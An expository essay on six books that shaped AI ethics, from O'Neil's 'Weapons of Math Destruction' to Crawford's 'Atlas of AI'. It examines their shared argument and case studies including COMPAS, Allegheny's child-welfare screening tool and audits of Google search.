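# Six founding books of AI ethics, from O'Neil to Crawford

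## The six books and the argument they share

Between 2016 and 2021, six authors working in the United States published books about the computer systems that companies and governments use to sort, score and watch people. The books are Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*. They gave much of its vocabulary to the AI ethics movement, a loose alliance of researchers, journalists and campaigners who study the harm that automated systems already do, above all to poor people, women and racial minorities.

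### Models, proxies and errors

A model is a simplified representation of a process, which a person or a program uses to predict what will happen. O'Neil, in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, starts with a harmless example, her own sense of what her family will eat for dinner. One son loves chicken and hates hamburgers, another will eat only pasta, and she revises her expectations after every meal. To turn this model into a computer program, she would enter each day's dishes and each person's response, and the program would look for patterns in these records, which are called training data. She would also add rules of her own, such as a limit on Pop-Tarts. The model includes her values from the start, because she judges a dinner partly by how healthy it is, and her sons might judge it differently.

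The builders of a model often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place. A lender who wants to know whether an applicant will repay may look at the applicant's zip code or choice of words. O'Neil contrasts this with baseball, where statisticians work with the hits and strikes themselves and can check their predictions against a dozen or so new games a day.

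A feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data that later train or confirm it, lacks that kind of correction. Suppose police use a model to assign patrols, and it directs them to a district with many past arrests. More officers make more arrests there, the arrests enter the record, and the next forecast rates the district even higher, whether or not crime has risen. The law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed O'Neil's book for Jotwell in 2017, contrasts two uses of test results in schools. Teachers who use them to find out what pupils have not learned can change the lessons and test again. A school district that uses the same results to fire the bottom five per cent of its teachers assumes the test is valid and leaves itself no way to check.

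A false positive is a case that a model or a person flags wrongly. The best-known figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants on their risk of committing new crimes. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked for new charges over the following two years. Among defendants with no new charge, the program had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those with a new charge, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants as lower risk. Overall accuracy was 61 per cent and roughly equal for the two groups, so it did not reveal this difference in the kind of mistake. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis. A new charge is also only a proxy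 for a new crime, since the police do not catch every offender or watch every neighbourhood equally.

### The belief that data are neutral

The six authors wrote against the belief that a decision made from data is neutral. The belief has some basis, since judges and caseworkers have prejudices and bad days, while a formula treats identical inputs identically. ProPublica acknowledged that if computers could predict new crimes accurately, courts could be fairer and more selective about whom they lock up. Eubanks (2018), in *The Digital Poorhouse*, a magazine extract from her book, writes that over the previous forty years institutions had handed machines many decisions on jobs, mortgages and public services that people used to make.

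Two earlier works introduced parts of the argument. Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, examined how Silicon Valley and Wall Street firms use secrecy to protect automated judgments that the public had long assumed were neutral and technical. "Machine Bias", published in May 2016, supplied the argument's most-quoted numbers. A day later, O'Neil (2016) wrote on her blog, in *ProPublica report*, that her forthcoming book dealt with the same class of models.

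| Book and year | Author's training | Subject | Central concept | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weapons of Math Destruction*, 2016 | O'Neil: mathematics, then finance and data science | Scoring in schools, courts, hiring and credit | Weapon of math destruction: a scoring model that is opaque, widely used and damaging | Regular audits, with the burden of proof on companies |
| *Algorithms of Oppression*, 2018 | Noble: library and information science, after a career in advertising | Google Search | Technological redlining: discrimination by digital classification | Break up and regulate Google; build noncommercial search engines |
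| *Automating Inequality*, 2018 | Eubanks: political science and technology studies | Welfare, housing and child protection | Digital poorhouse: automated systems that monitor, sort and punish users of public services | Dismantle the digital poorhouse |
| *Race After Technology*, 2019 | Benjamin: sociology | Race in everyday and police technology | New Jim Code: technology that reproduces racial inequality while seeming more objective than what it replaced | "Abolitionist" tools, beginning with the imagination of a society without prisons |
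| *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, 2019 | Zuboff: social psychology; business school professor | Google, Facebook and the trade in personal data | Behavioural surplus: data beyond what is needed to serve users, used to predict what they will do | Outlaw markets in predictions of behaviour |
| *Atlas of AI*, 2021 | Crawford: media and technology studies | The supply chain of AI | Extraction: the taking of minerals and energy, labour and data | Refusal to use AI where it entrenches power |

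### The argument, premise by premise

The common argument has four premises and a conclusion. O'Neil, Noble, Eubanks, Benjamin and Crawford hold all four premises, and Crawford extends them to mines and warehouses. Zuboff differs from the others on inequality, and O'Neil is the most cautious about the conclusion.

**Models embody choices.** Someone decides what to predict, which records to use and what counts as success. O'Neil calls models "opinions embedded in mathematics" (quoted in Martin, 2017, *Mathematical models*). Eubanks applies the point to institutions. She told a radio interviewer, in a remark collected on her website, that automation moves discretion from front-line caseworkers to the economists, analysts and programmers who build the system. Zuboff (2019), in an article for the journal *New Labor Forum*, applies it to the business model. She argues that Google's chief executive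 Eric Schmidt was passing off a commercial decision as a property of the machine when he said in 2009 that search engines retain people's search histories for some time.

**The choices carry existing inequality.** The books differ over how much this depends on prejudiced individuals. In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble (2018) points to openly sexist and racist attitudes among people who build search software, but those attitudes are weak evidence about any particular search result. Benjamin's argument is stronger because it doesn't require a prejudiced programmer. In a passage that Omar Zahzah quotes in a review for Full Stop, she observes that courtrooms and banks have no brains either and still produce racist outcomes. According to a summary of her book by the research institute Data & Society, designers may amplify racial hierarchies outright, ignore social divisions and so copy them,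 or try to fix bias and make it worse. O'Neil explains the problem through proxies, such as a zip code, which can stand in for race in a country where people of different races live apart.

**An appearance of neutrality protects the result from challenge.** This premise combines two obstacles, secrecy and trust, that are easier to judge separately. ProPublica reported that neither defendants nor the public could see the calculations behind a COMPAS score. Publishing the source code would help with secrecy but do little about trust, because people who believe that a number is objective have no reason to ask how it was calculated. O'Neil and Zuboff write a good deal about secrecy, while Benjamin, Noble and Crawford care more about trust. Noble objects when journalists and companies call an offensive search result a "glitch", because the word implies a nearly perfect system that has failed once.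 In a 2021 interview with MIT Technology Review, Crawford blamed the technical literature for a picture of AI as objective and neutral, and cited the field's standard textbook, which describes agents that take the best possible action.

**The harm falls on those least able to contest it.** The models O'Neil criticises tend to hurt the poor and make life easier for the well-off, according to InfoQ's *Book Review*. A summary from the Social Science Research Council says Eubanks holds that everyone lives under the new regime of data, but that its most invasive and punitive systems target the poor. She gave the Australian broadcaster ABC a two-question test for designers: does the system increase the self-determination of poor and working people, and would anyone tolerate it if it were aimed at somebody else? Zuboff instead describes a conflict between surveillance capital, which has spread from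 Silicon Valley to every economic sector, and whole societies, "right down to each individual member". Writing in Full Stop, Zahzah found attention to unequal harm missing from Zuboff's long book, and cited Benjamin's remark that people do not all face the dangers of exposure in equal measure.

**So the problem is political, and technical repair is not enough.** This conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. If models embody choices, better choices might give better models, and a company could test for false positives by race and correct them. To show that such repairs are not enough, an author needs one more premise, either that the people in charge gain from the present arrangement or that a fairer tool would still serve an unjust institution. Noble and Zuboff supply the first with their accounts of advertising revenue, and Eubanks and Benjamin supply the second. New America's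 *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse*, an article on Eubanks's book, gives the example of American lawmakers in the 1990s who hoped that plastic payment cards would spare food-stamp recipients the contempt they met when they paid with coupons. The cards worked, but the racialised stigma of welfare stayed. Still, Eubanks told the magazine Slate that a system could turn out quite differently if its designers started from the aim of giving people everything they are entitled to.

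### Where the remedies part

O'Neil has the most faith that algorithms can be fixed. Daily Kos' *The Equations Will Ruin Us All* (2017) quotes a passage in which she asks companies to audit their algorithms regularly for legality, fairness and accuracy, but declines to outlaw algorithms or force companies to publish them. She founded ORCAA, a firm that does such audits. The Daily Kos reviewer thought her proposal far too mild and wanted public inspection of models and strict limits on where anyone may use them. Ohm admired the book but complained in Jotwell that it offered little on policy and that its calls for new laws were unrealistic.

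The other books propose different kinds of remedy. An accuracy audit would not address Zuboff's concern, because the danger she describes grows as predictions improve. She would close the market in human futures. In a 2019 talk reported in Flyverbom's *Digital powers*, she asked why societies that forbid the sale of human organs should allow this trade. She objects to the economic system rather than to digital technology as such, and calls the technology the puppet and the system the puppet master. Noble wants large technology monopolies broken up and regulated, and she argues for noncommercial search engines, so her plan needs new public institutions as well as prohibitions. Eubanks and Benjamin want to take down systems that might pass an audit. Crawford's refusal begins a step earlier, with the question of whether to use AI in a school or a hospital at all.

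A government could adopt several of these remedies together, for example by auditing credit scores and banning the sale of behavioural predictions. They conflict most over systems that ration public help or assign punishment, because audits may make permanent the systems that Eubanks and Benjamin would abolish.

### Present harms before speculative ones

The movement also holds that the harms AI already causes deserve attention before the dangers of superintelligence. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of machines that surpass human intelligence, and their warnings had drawn millions of dollars and many conferences. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times article from June 2016, Crawford called this a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into machine-learning systems. She wrote that the loudest voices in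 the debate were affluent white men, for whom a superintelligent predator might well be the biggest threat, but that for people who already face bias, "the threats are here". That October, in the Nature article *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about the future were drawing researchers away from the real risks of deployed systems.

One objection is that the two concerns need not compete. Opaque models, badly chosen proxies and unaccountable companies are a problem for welfare applicants today, and would be a greater one with more powerful systems. Rules that require outside testing or make developers liable for damage serve both causes. Calling the distant danger a "distraction" also assumes that attention to it reduces attention to present harms, which is an empirical claim. Crawford's article offers evidence that the distant danger attracted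 money, but this doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. The wealth and race of the people who worry about the distant danger are not evidence for or against their view.

Crawford's side can reply that research budgets and legislators' time are limited in the short term, so someone has to set priorities. People who have never had a benefit claim refused by a computer are likely to undervalue that harm, even if their other fears are sound. This is a good reason to include more people in setting priorities, but it gives much less support to dismissing future risks. However apt the word "speculative" was for those risks in 2016, it becomes less so as AI systems become more capable. Zuboff does not fit the division, since she spends much of her book warning about a future to which she thinks present practices are leading.

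### How the books became a canon

Critics and prize juries quickly recognised the books. O'Neil's became a New York Times best-seller and was longlisted for the National Book Award. It also won the Euler Book Prize, which the Mathematical Association of America gives to books likely to improve the public's view of mathematics, although O'Neil's is about the damage mathematics can do. In 2020, Benjamin's won the Brooklyn Public Library's nonfiction award and a prize from a section of the American Sociological Association. Eubanks's was shortlisted for the Stephan Russo Book Prize, and Noble later became a MacArthur Fellow. Barack Obama put Zuboff's on his list of favourite books of 2019, and Flyverbom finds her ideas in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* and an album by DJ Shadow. *Atlas of AI* has won three international prizes and appeared in fourteen languages, according to Crawford's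 website.

Teachers then used the books well beyond computer science. At the City University of New York, a Graduate Center course site has notes on both *Weapons of Math Destruction* and *Algorithms of Oppression*, and English courses elsewhere in the university have assigned Noble's first chapter and Crawford's introduction. A course site at the University of Paris 1 has extracts from Noble and Zuboff, and LitCharts publishes a study guide to *Weapons of Math Destruction*. These examples show how varied the teaching was but give little evidence of how common it was. Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias*, which opened at the Sundance festival in January 2020, featured O'Neil, Noble and Eubanks alongside Joy Buolamwini and other researchers. By then the field had an annual academic conference, FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

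The canon is nonetheless retrospective. O'Neil wrote about "big data", Eubanks about "high-tech tools", and Zuboff distinguished surveillance capitalism from the machine intelligence it depends on. Noble wrote about a search engine, though she predicted that artificial intelligence would become a major human rights issue of the century. Only Crawford put AI in her title. Readers and authors had begun to link the books before hers appeared. Noble lists Crawford and Pasquale among her fellow critics, Zahzah places Benjamin beside O'Neil, and Flyverbom connects Zuboff with O'Neil and Pasquale.

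Influence on law is harder to establish. Flyverbom reports that Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission, took up Zuboff's ideas, and Crawford has advised the United Nations, the White House and the European Parliament. This is evidence of access to policymakers, but legislators rarely record which book changed their minds. In these years they were also hearing similar arguments from journalists, lawyers and civil-rights groups, some of whom had made them first.

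## Scoring models and the poor: O'Neil and Eubanks

O'Neil and Eubanks both write about scores used to decide what happens to poor people. O'Neil, who had built models for a hedge fund and for advertising companies, asks which features make a model dangerous. Eubanks starts with families who need food, housing or medical care, and asks how the system affects them.

### Three tests for a dangerous model

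In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil tests models for opacity, scale and damage. A model is opaque if the people it scores cannot find out how it works, or even that it exists. It has scale if institutions apply it to large numbers of people, or could easily begin to. It does damage if a bad score deprives people of something important, such as a job, a loan or their freedom. These are matters of degree, and a weapon of math destruction is a model that does badly on all three.

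Baseball statistics have scale, since they cover every professional player, and they can end a career. But they are not opaque, because any fan can look them up. Clubs keep some formulas secret, but a player who thinks a club has undervalued him can still point to his record.

A teacher in Washington, D.C., had no such record to point to. In 2009 the city's schools introduced an evaluation system called IMPACT. For teachers of reading and mathematics in the tested grades, half the evaluation came from a value-added score, the gap between their pupils' test results and the results a model had predicted for those pupils. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, was praised by her principal and her pupils' parents, but she lost her job in 2011 along with 205 colleagues. Nobody could explain her score, but she suspected that staff at her pupils' previous school had corrected their answers on earlier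 tests, which would have inflated the predictions and made an ordinary year look like a decline.

O'Neil's main objection is statistical. A class of 25 or 30 pupils is too small to separate good teaching from luck, and one New York teacher in her book scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. She describes the Washington model as "a random number generator pretty much". That is too strong for value-added scores in general, because errors partly cancel out over many classes and years, but they have little chance to do so when a teacher is dismissed on a year or two of data.

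Washington cut the weight of the value-added score to 35 per cent in 2012 but kept the wider system. In Houston, which used a similar score, a federal judge ruled in 2017 that teachers could pursue a constitutional due process claim because they could not check the calculation. The district then agreed not to dismiss teachers on scores they could not verify.

O'Neil's example from policing is PredPol, a program that forecast where crimes would happen from the type, place and time of earlier ones. Whether it creates a feedback loop depends on which crimes are included in the data. Victims usually report a burglary wherever the police are patrolling, whereas drug use and vagrancy enter the records mainly when an officer sees them. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and each patrol records five of them. If the first district starts with two patrols and the second with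 one, police will record ten offences in the first and five in the second, and a forecast based on those records will keep the extra patrol in the first. The loop is much weaker if the data include only burglary reports, but it can still occur because people in some neighbourhoods trust the police less and call them less often.

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, one of its first customers, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police forces, took over parts of Geolitica's technology.

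### O'Neil's definition ten years later

In a July 2026 podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, O'Neil gave a different list. She said three things make an algorithm terrifying: it is secret, no one is in charge of checking its results or answering for its mistakes, and people have no choice about using it. She no longer lists scale, and she takes damage for granted. Complexity never mattered to her. Some of the scores that judges consult at sentencing are questionnaires whose points a clerk could add up.

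The 2016 tests describe a model, while the 2026 list mostly describes the institution that uses it. O'Neil accepts this, and says that when she audits algorithms she is really auditing bureaucracies. The new list covers a crude scoring sheet used in a single courthouse, which the scale test might exclude. It also covers many offices that have never had a computer, so it no longer identifies a danger specific to mathematics.

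Her work as an auditor helps to explain the change. While writing the book she analysed a payday lender's data for the attorney general of Illinois, in a case that involved no scoring model. The lender made borrowers buy insurance that never paid out, and she calculated that this pushed the effective annual interest rate above 500 per cent, against a state limit of about 36 per cent.

O'Neil founded her auditing firm, ORCAA, expecting companies to pay to avoid lawsuits over biased hiring software, but few were worried enough. Much of her work now provides evidence for the people bringing such lawsuits, and she has added a nonprofit for lawyers whose clients cannot afford her fees. A woman rejected by a biased hiring model can seldom prove that she lost the job because of the bias, since the employer may also have had a valid reason. Data on all the applicants can show the bias and support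 compensation for the whole group. O'Neil welcomes a new Illinois law that requires audits, but she warns that some of her competitors will write whatever a client wants, and she wants auditors to publish their methods.

### The digital poorhouse

Eubanks takes her central image from the county poorhouses of the nineteenth century, which made relief so unpleasant that only the desperate would ask for it. She calls the automated systems that now police users of public services the "digital poorhouse". These systems don't confine people as the poorhouses did, but their records on a family can last for decades. *Automating Inequality* describes three such systems.

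In 2006 Indiana signed a contract worth more than a billion dollars with IBM and its partners to automate applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash benefits. Call centres and scanned documents replaced local caseworkers, and a missing signature could count as "failure to cooperate". Over three years the state refused about a million applications, 54 per cent more than in the three years before. It cancelled the contract in 2009, and a court later ordered IBM to pay about $78 million in damages.

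In Los Angeles, homeless people answered intimate questions about their health, drug use and sexual history, and a score ranked them for scarce housing. Most got no home, but their answers stayed in a database that many agencies could consult. The firm behind the questionnaire announced plans in 2020 to phase it out.

Researchers have extensively studied the third example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which is still in use. Unlike with the other two, the county's officials were open about it and meant to protect children.

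### How the Allegheny tool works

State law requires an investigation when a report to the county's hotline alleges child abuse. Most reports allege neglect, and for these a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The AFST is used only for this decision.

The model estimates the probability that a court will order each child in the household removed from home within two years. It uses earlier child-welfare reports, jail and juvenile probation records, birth records and, in some versions, records of public benefits and mental health services. Race is not an input. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, where 20 marks the top 5 per cent of the cases on which the developers tested the model. The screener sees only the household's highest score.

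According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), if the highest score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of a number, and the report goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. If no score exceeds 12 and every child is at least seven, the default is to screen the report out. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

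The county uses removal as a proxy for harm because it can count only what its own agency and the courts did. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* conflates the two when it describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. The first version of the model also predicted whether someone would report the family again. Eubanks criticised this proxy because neighbours and former partners can make malicious calls. The county later dropped it, saying that a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

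### The records of the poor

Eubanks's strongest argument is that the county knows a great deal about parents who use a public clinic and very little about those who pay a private therapist. Suppose 1,000 reported families use public clinics and another 1,000 use private ones. In each group, 200 families have the same risk marker, such as a parent's treatment for addiction. The county's records show the marker for 90 per cent of those 200 families in the public group and 10 per cent in the private group. A model that relies on the marker therefore flags 180 families in the first group and 20 in the second, although the marker is equally common in both.

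All 200 flags are correct about the marker, so a check for false positives would find no errors. The model's mistake is to miss the 180 families with private doctors. This is unfair to the flagged families if an investigation is mostly a burden, and it fails the children of better-off families if an investigation mostly protects children. Removal data will not readily reveal the mistake either, because a family that nobody investigates is unlikely to lose a child to foster care.

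The county objected to her account in January 2018, and Eubanks (2018) replied on her website. She quoted Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office, as saying, "We definitely oversample the poor." She inferred from the county's statement that using public services raised the scores of 55 per cent of families. She also complained that the county had published the variables but not their weights, so outsiders could not tell how each one affected the score.

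Her last point was weaker. Supervisors had dismissed 30 per cent of the cases with the highest scores, and she took this as a sign of an unacceptable error rate, but the dismissals don't show whether the supervisors or the model was right.

The American Civil Liberties Union did obtain the weights, along with the training data, and published an audit of a version in use in 2021. The audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, found that scoring a household by its highest-scoring child would label 33 per cent of Black households high-risk, against 20 per cent of others. Household size did not explain the difference. Some inputs recorded whether a person had ever been in the county jail or eligible for public benefits, which a parent cannot change. At least one of the benefits markers applied to 97 per cent of the reported Black households and 80 per cent of the others.

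The auditors then retrained the model without certain inputs. The developers' measure of accuracy was the probability that the model ranked a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not. Without juvenile probation records, that probability fell from 0.739 to 0.737, and dropping the mental health data and the "ever" markers as well lowered it by less than 0.01 in total. This average could hide larger changes among the highest scores. Still, the county could have left out the most contested records with little loss of accuracy, so keeping them was a policy choice.

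The AFST has a mixed record on O'Neil's tests. The county has opened its data to critics and paid for outside evaluations, which is far more than Washington's teachers got. The AFST does worst on the condition she added in 2026, because parents cannot opt out.

### Compared with the people it replaces

The main objection to both books is that they compare models with an ideal rather than with the real alternative, a tired official working by phone. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners without the tool investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. These figures are partly circular, since the model defines which cases are high-risk, but they show that the old decisions only loosely followed the information on file.

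In the first large test, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University led a comparison of about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with 34,000 reported afterwards. The county summarised the results in *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Investigators, who could not see the score, found more often than before that a screened-in child needed further help. Decisions to screen out became slightly less accurate, and screeners became no more consistent with one another. Staff investigated only 61 per cent of the reports that the tool marked for automatic investigation. The county had changed its rules on home visits when it introduced the tool, so the evaluation could not isolate the tool's effect.

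The racial gap in opened cases also narrowed, in part because the county opened more cases on white families. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that opposes needless removals, conceded that the tool had reduced a disparity but objected to the way it had done so, since more unnecessary investigations help no one, even if they make treatment more equal.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, July 2026), the fullest study of race, examined nearly 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. The tool cut this gap by 3.3 points, or 31 per cent. It cut the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, about 48 per cent, though this estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent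 level.

The screening gap narrowed most among reports with high scores, where investigation is the default, and the change lasted there. Across all reports, the gap partly reopened in later years. The study also addresses objections like NCCPR's. Investigations that led to no removal within six months became slightly less common for both races, although they rose among reports with the highest scores. Dismissed reports that were followed by a removal within six months fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children.

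Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract and still work with the county. This makes replication by others more valuable, though it doesn't invalidate the results. The paper also uses removal, the outcome the model predicts, as its measure of a correct decision.

In a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together*) gave teams of social workers access to a similar score for a random selection of reported families, then looked at hospital records. The results therefore don't depend on a before-and-after comparison or on the agency's own measure. In the February 2026 version of the paper, with 4,681 in the trial, access to the score reduced children's admissions for injury by 21 per cent, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. An earlier version had put the reduction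 at 29 per cent. This is the best evidence that such a tool can protect children. It is weaker evidence about race, because Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample. The trial also didn't test Allegheny's default rule, because a high score in Larimer triggered no automatic action and workers were free to ignore it.

A second trial supports the same conclusion. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial gaps showed no sign of widening. But where a score predicts removal, as Allegheny's does, removing more high-scoring children would make its forecasts look more accurate whether or not each removal was right. O'Neil describes this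 kind of feedback loop, which only an outside measure, such as hospital records, can break.

These studies compare people deciding with a score to people deciding without one. The model on its own does worse. A 2022 Associated Press investigation, published by the Pulitzer Center, cited research finding that the AFST alone, choosing a similar number of cases, would recommend investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of the others. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that nobody designed the tool to work alone. That is fair, but the favourable results come from screeners and the tool working together, and would not hold if the screeners lost their discretion. That discretion proved useful in the tool's first year, when a software fault displayed some wrong scores. The screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they could not see, better than the wrong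 ones they were shown.

When a listener asked O'Neil whether critics hold AI to a higher standard than humans, she called it "a fair question" and said that an institution should run the human and automated processes side by side before it switches. By her account, the school districts never did this because they could not agree on what good teaching was. The teacher scores fail her standard, but the Larimer trial comes close to meeting it. On the present evidence, human screeners do better with a risk score than without one, and the fear that such scores must widen racial gaps has not been confirmed.

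### What the comparisons leave out

Eubanks's complaint was mainly about class, so a narrower gap between Black and white families does not answer it. Nearly all the reported Black households and most of the others had a benefits marker, so a model could treat the races more equally and still treat poor families of both more harshly. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, found such a pattern in more than a million investigations across 121 counties. After agencies adopted risk scores, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among poor children, with no fall in repeat cases. Those agencies used the scores during investigations rather than at the hotline, so the result does not apply directly to Allegheny. In Colorado, simulations by Grimon and Mills suggest that relying on the algorithm alone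 would have meant investigating low-income children disproportionately, and that workers limited this.

The tool also cannot change which families are reported. About half of Allegheny's neglect reports involve a Black child, in a county where 13.5 per cent of residents are Black. Fairer decisions about each report would not correct that imbalance or settle whether a poor family needs an investigator or money for rent.

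Adjusting statistically for the risk score cannot resolve the problem of the missing records, because the score is built from those same incomplete records. Hospital data could, since hospitals treat children regardless of their parents' insurance. Researchers could compare later injuries among publicly and privately insured children who were reported and had the same AFST score. If Eubanks is right, the comparison will show that the privately insured children were in more danger than their scores indicated.

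## Racism in technology that looks neutral: Noble and Benjamin

Noble and Benjamin try to explain how a system can treat people differently by race when nobody designed it to. Noble concentrates on Google and what its search engine shows about Black women and girls. Benjamin finds a similar pattern in technologies as different as colour film and electronic monitoring.

### Technological redlining

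American lenders once refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, which they outlined in red on their maps, a practice known as redlining. Noble also uses the word for subtler practices, such as charging Black and Latino customers higher interest rates or premiums. In technological redlining, software sorts people, or information about them, in ways that deepen racial inequality. The comparison with lending is loose, because banks denied residents mortgages, whereas a search engine that links Black girls with pornography harms them mainly through what they and others come to believe.

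Her main example dates from 2009, when a friend suggested that she google "black girls". In an extract from the book in Time, she recalls a first page full of pornography, although she had typed no sexual word. She later used the search in her classes, which she described in *Missed Connections* (2012), an article for the feminist magazine Bitch, republished by the AI Incident Database. She asked her students to imagine a girl of eight or sixteen looking for material for a school report. When a pornographic site came up first, they tried quotation marks and checked that their search histories weren't affecting the results. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, reports that Noble's 2013 study found five sexualised results in the top ten, and only three blogs about the social or cultural lives of Black women and girls.

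Noble blames advertising, popularity and the people who build search engines. Pornography companies could afford to buy keywords and promote their sites, and users' clicks then helped those sites rise. Small organisations could rarely compete, though the nonprofit Black Girls Rock! reached the first page while promoting a television special. In the 2012 article she went further and wrote, citing a report by the group Consumer Watchdog, that Google moved its advertisers' sites up the results.

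Noble adds that Google employed few Black women, and that engineering degrees teach almost nothing about the history of racial stereotypes. These points explain Google's slowness to catch the problem better than they explain how pornography reached the top of its search results. She does not expect better hiring to solve the problem, because individual engineers have much less power than the company.

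The gravest case in the book is that of Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. Roof had searched for information on crimes by Black people against white people and, according to a review in Leonardo, reached the website of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Most crime takes place within racial groups, but the results did not correct his premise. Christian (2019), reviewing the book for the International Journal of Communication, quotes Noble's point that search results cannot "intercede in the framing of a question". This is a real limitation of a ranked list of links. The case is weaker evidence that Google made Roof a murderer, because it relies on his own account and he may already have been looking for confirmation when he typed the query.

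Noble proposes a noncommercial search engine that would colour-code its results, with pornography in red, commerce in green and entertainment in orange, so that users could see what kind of page they were about to open. Public ownership would remove the advertising incentive, but somebody would still have to assign the colours. Noble's chapter on libraries shows how hard such classification can be. The Library of Congress has no advertisers, yet students had to campaign for two years against its subject heading "illegal aliens".

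### A dispute over one search result

In February 2018, about two weeks before the book came out, Noble posted a link to its Amazon page. The blurb said, in the present tense, that a search for "black girls" was likely to bring up sexually explicit terms and that "white girls" gave radically different results. Alexander Magoun, a historian at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, tried both searches and wrote from its History Center's Twitter account that the results didn't quite match the thesis, and that the images for "white girls" were arguably far worse.

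Ferguson, who takes Magoun's side in his column *In Search of Black and White*, lists the search results he saw. Those for "black girls" included Black Girls Rock!, the coding school Black Girls Code, videos of a dance and a fight, and news articles about suicide and prejudice. The first page for "white girls" was all about the 2016 film *White Girl*.

Noble replied that search results change, that she had written the book over several years, and that its thesis did not depend on comparing two results. Magoun said he was responding to the Amazon description. After many angry replies, he apologised on behalf of the IEEE and admitted that he had not read the book. Noble accepted the apology, which the centre's account later deleted. She told Gizmodo (2018) that the affair symbolised how often people dismiss research by women of colour.

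Digital Humanities Now's *Sexism, Twitter, and 'Algorithms of Oppression' (Round-Up)* (2018) includes a response by Colin Rhinesmith, who hoped that other men would stop questioning women of colour and examine their own assumptions. This is good advice about manners, but it is a poor way to treat factual claims, which anyone may check.

Magoun's criticism was right about the blurb but not about the book, in which Noble reports that Google changed the result about five months after her 2012 article. She does not claim that the article caused the change. The clean page Magoun saw was therefore consistent with her account, but his test could not show whether Google had dealt with the underlying problem or only its best-known symptom.

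### Audits of Google after the book

The association between race and pornography appeared again in Google's Keyword Planner, which advertisers use to decide which searches they want their ads to accompany. In July 2020 reporters at The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology companies, entered "Black girls" and received 435 suggestions. Google's filter flagged 203 of them as "adult ideas", and many of the other 232 were also pornographic. Most suggestions for Latina and Asian girls, and for boys of all three groups, were pornographic too. "White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions. After the reporters asked about this, Google removed the terms and said its filter had failed, but it did not explain why the results differed by race.

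LaToya Shambo, who runs a marketing firm called Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that the tool was reflecting what was on the internet. Pornography companies had published more material under those words than anyone writing for young Black women had. This is probably a large part of the explanation, and Google's spokesperson partly agreed. But if the tool had only reflected the internet, it would have returned something for "White girls" as well. The empty result suggests that Google had blocked the white terms and overlooked the others.

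Blocking search terms can also cause harm. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) reported that advertisers could not use "Black Lives Matter" or "Black power" to find videos for their ads, but could use "White lives matter" and "White power". Google then blocked almost all the hate terms on the reporters' list, but also blocked more phrases about racial justice, including "Black excellence" and "civil rights". According to The Markup's *Citing Markup Investigation, Civil Rights Group Demands Racial Equity Audit at Google* (2021), Google's new blocking method made it impossible to repeat the investigation.

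Urman and Makhortykh (2022) carried out the most systematic follow-up to Noble's work in *Foreign beauties want to meet you*. They combined 242 names of national, ethnic, regional and religious groups with seven words such as "women", "men" and "girls", which gave 1,694 queries. In July and August 2020 they ran every query on nine days, from servers in the United States and Ireland, and collected the first page of results. More than 80 per cent of the ads appeared on queries about women, and over 90 per cent of all ads led to dating or "mail-order bride" sites. Nearly all the queries that attracted the most ads were less popular than random queries with no ads, so popularity did not explain the difference.

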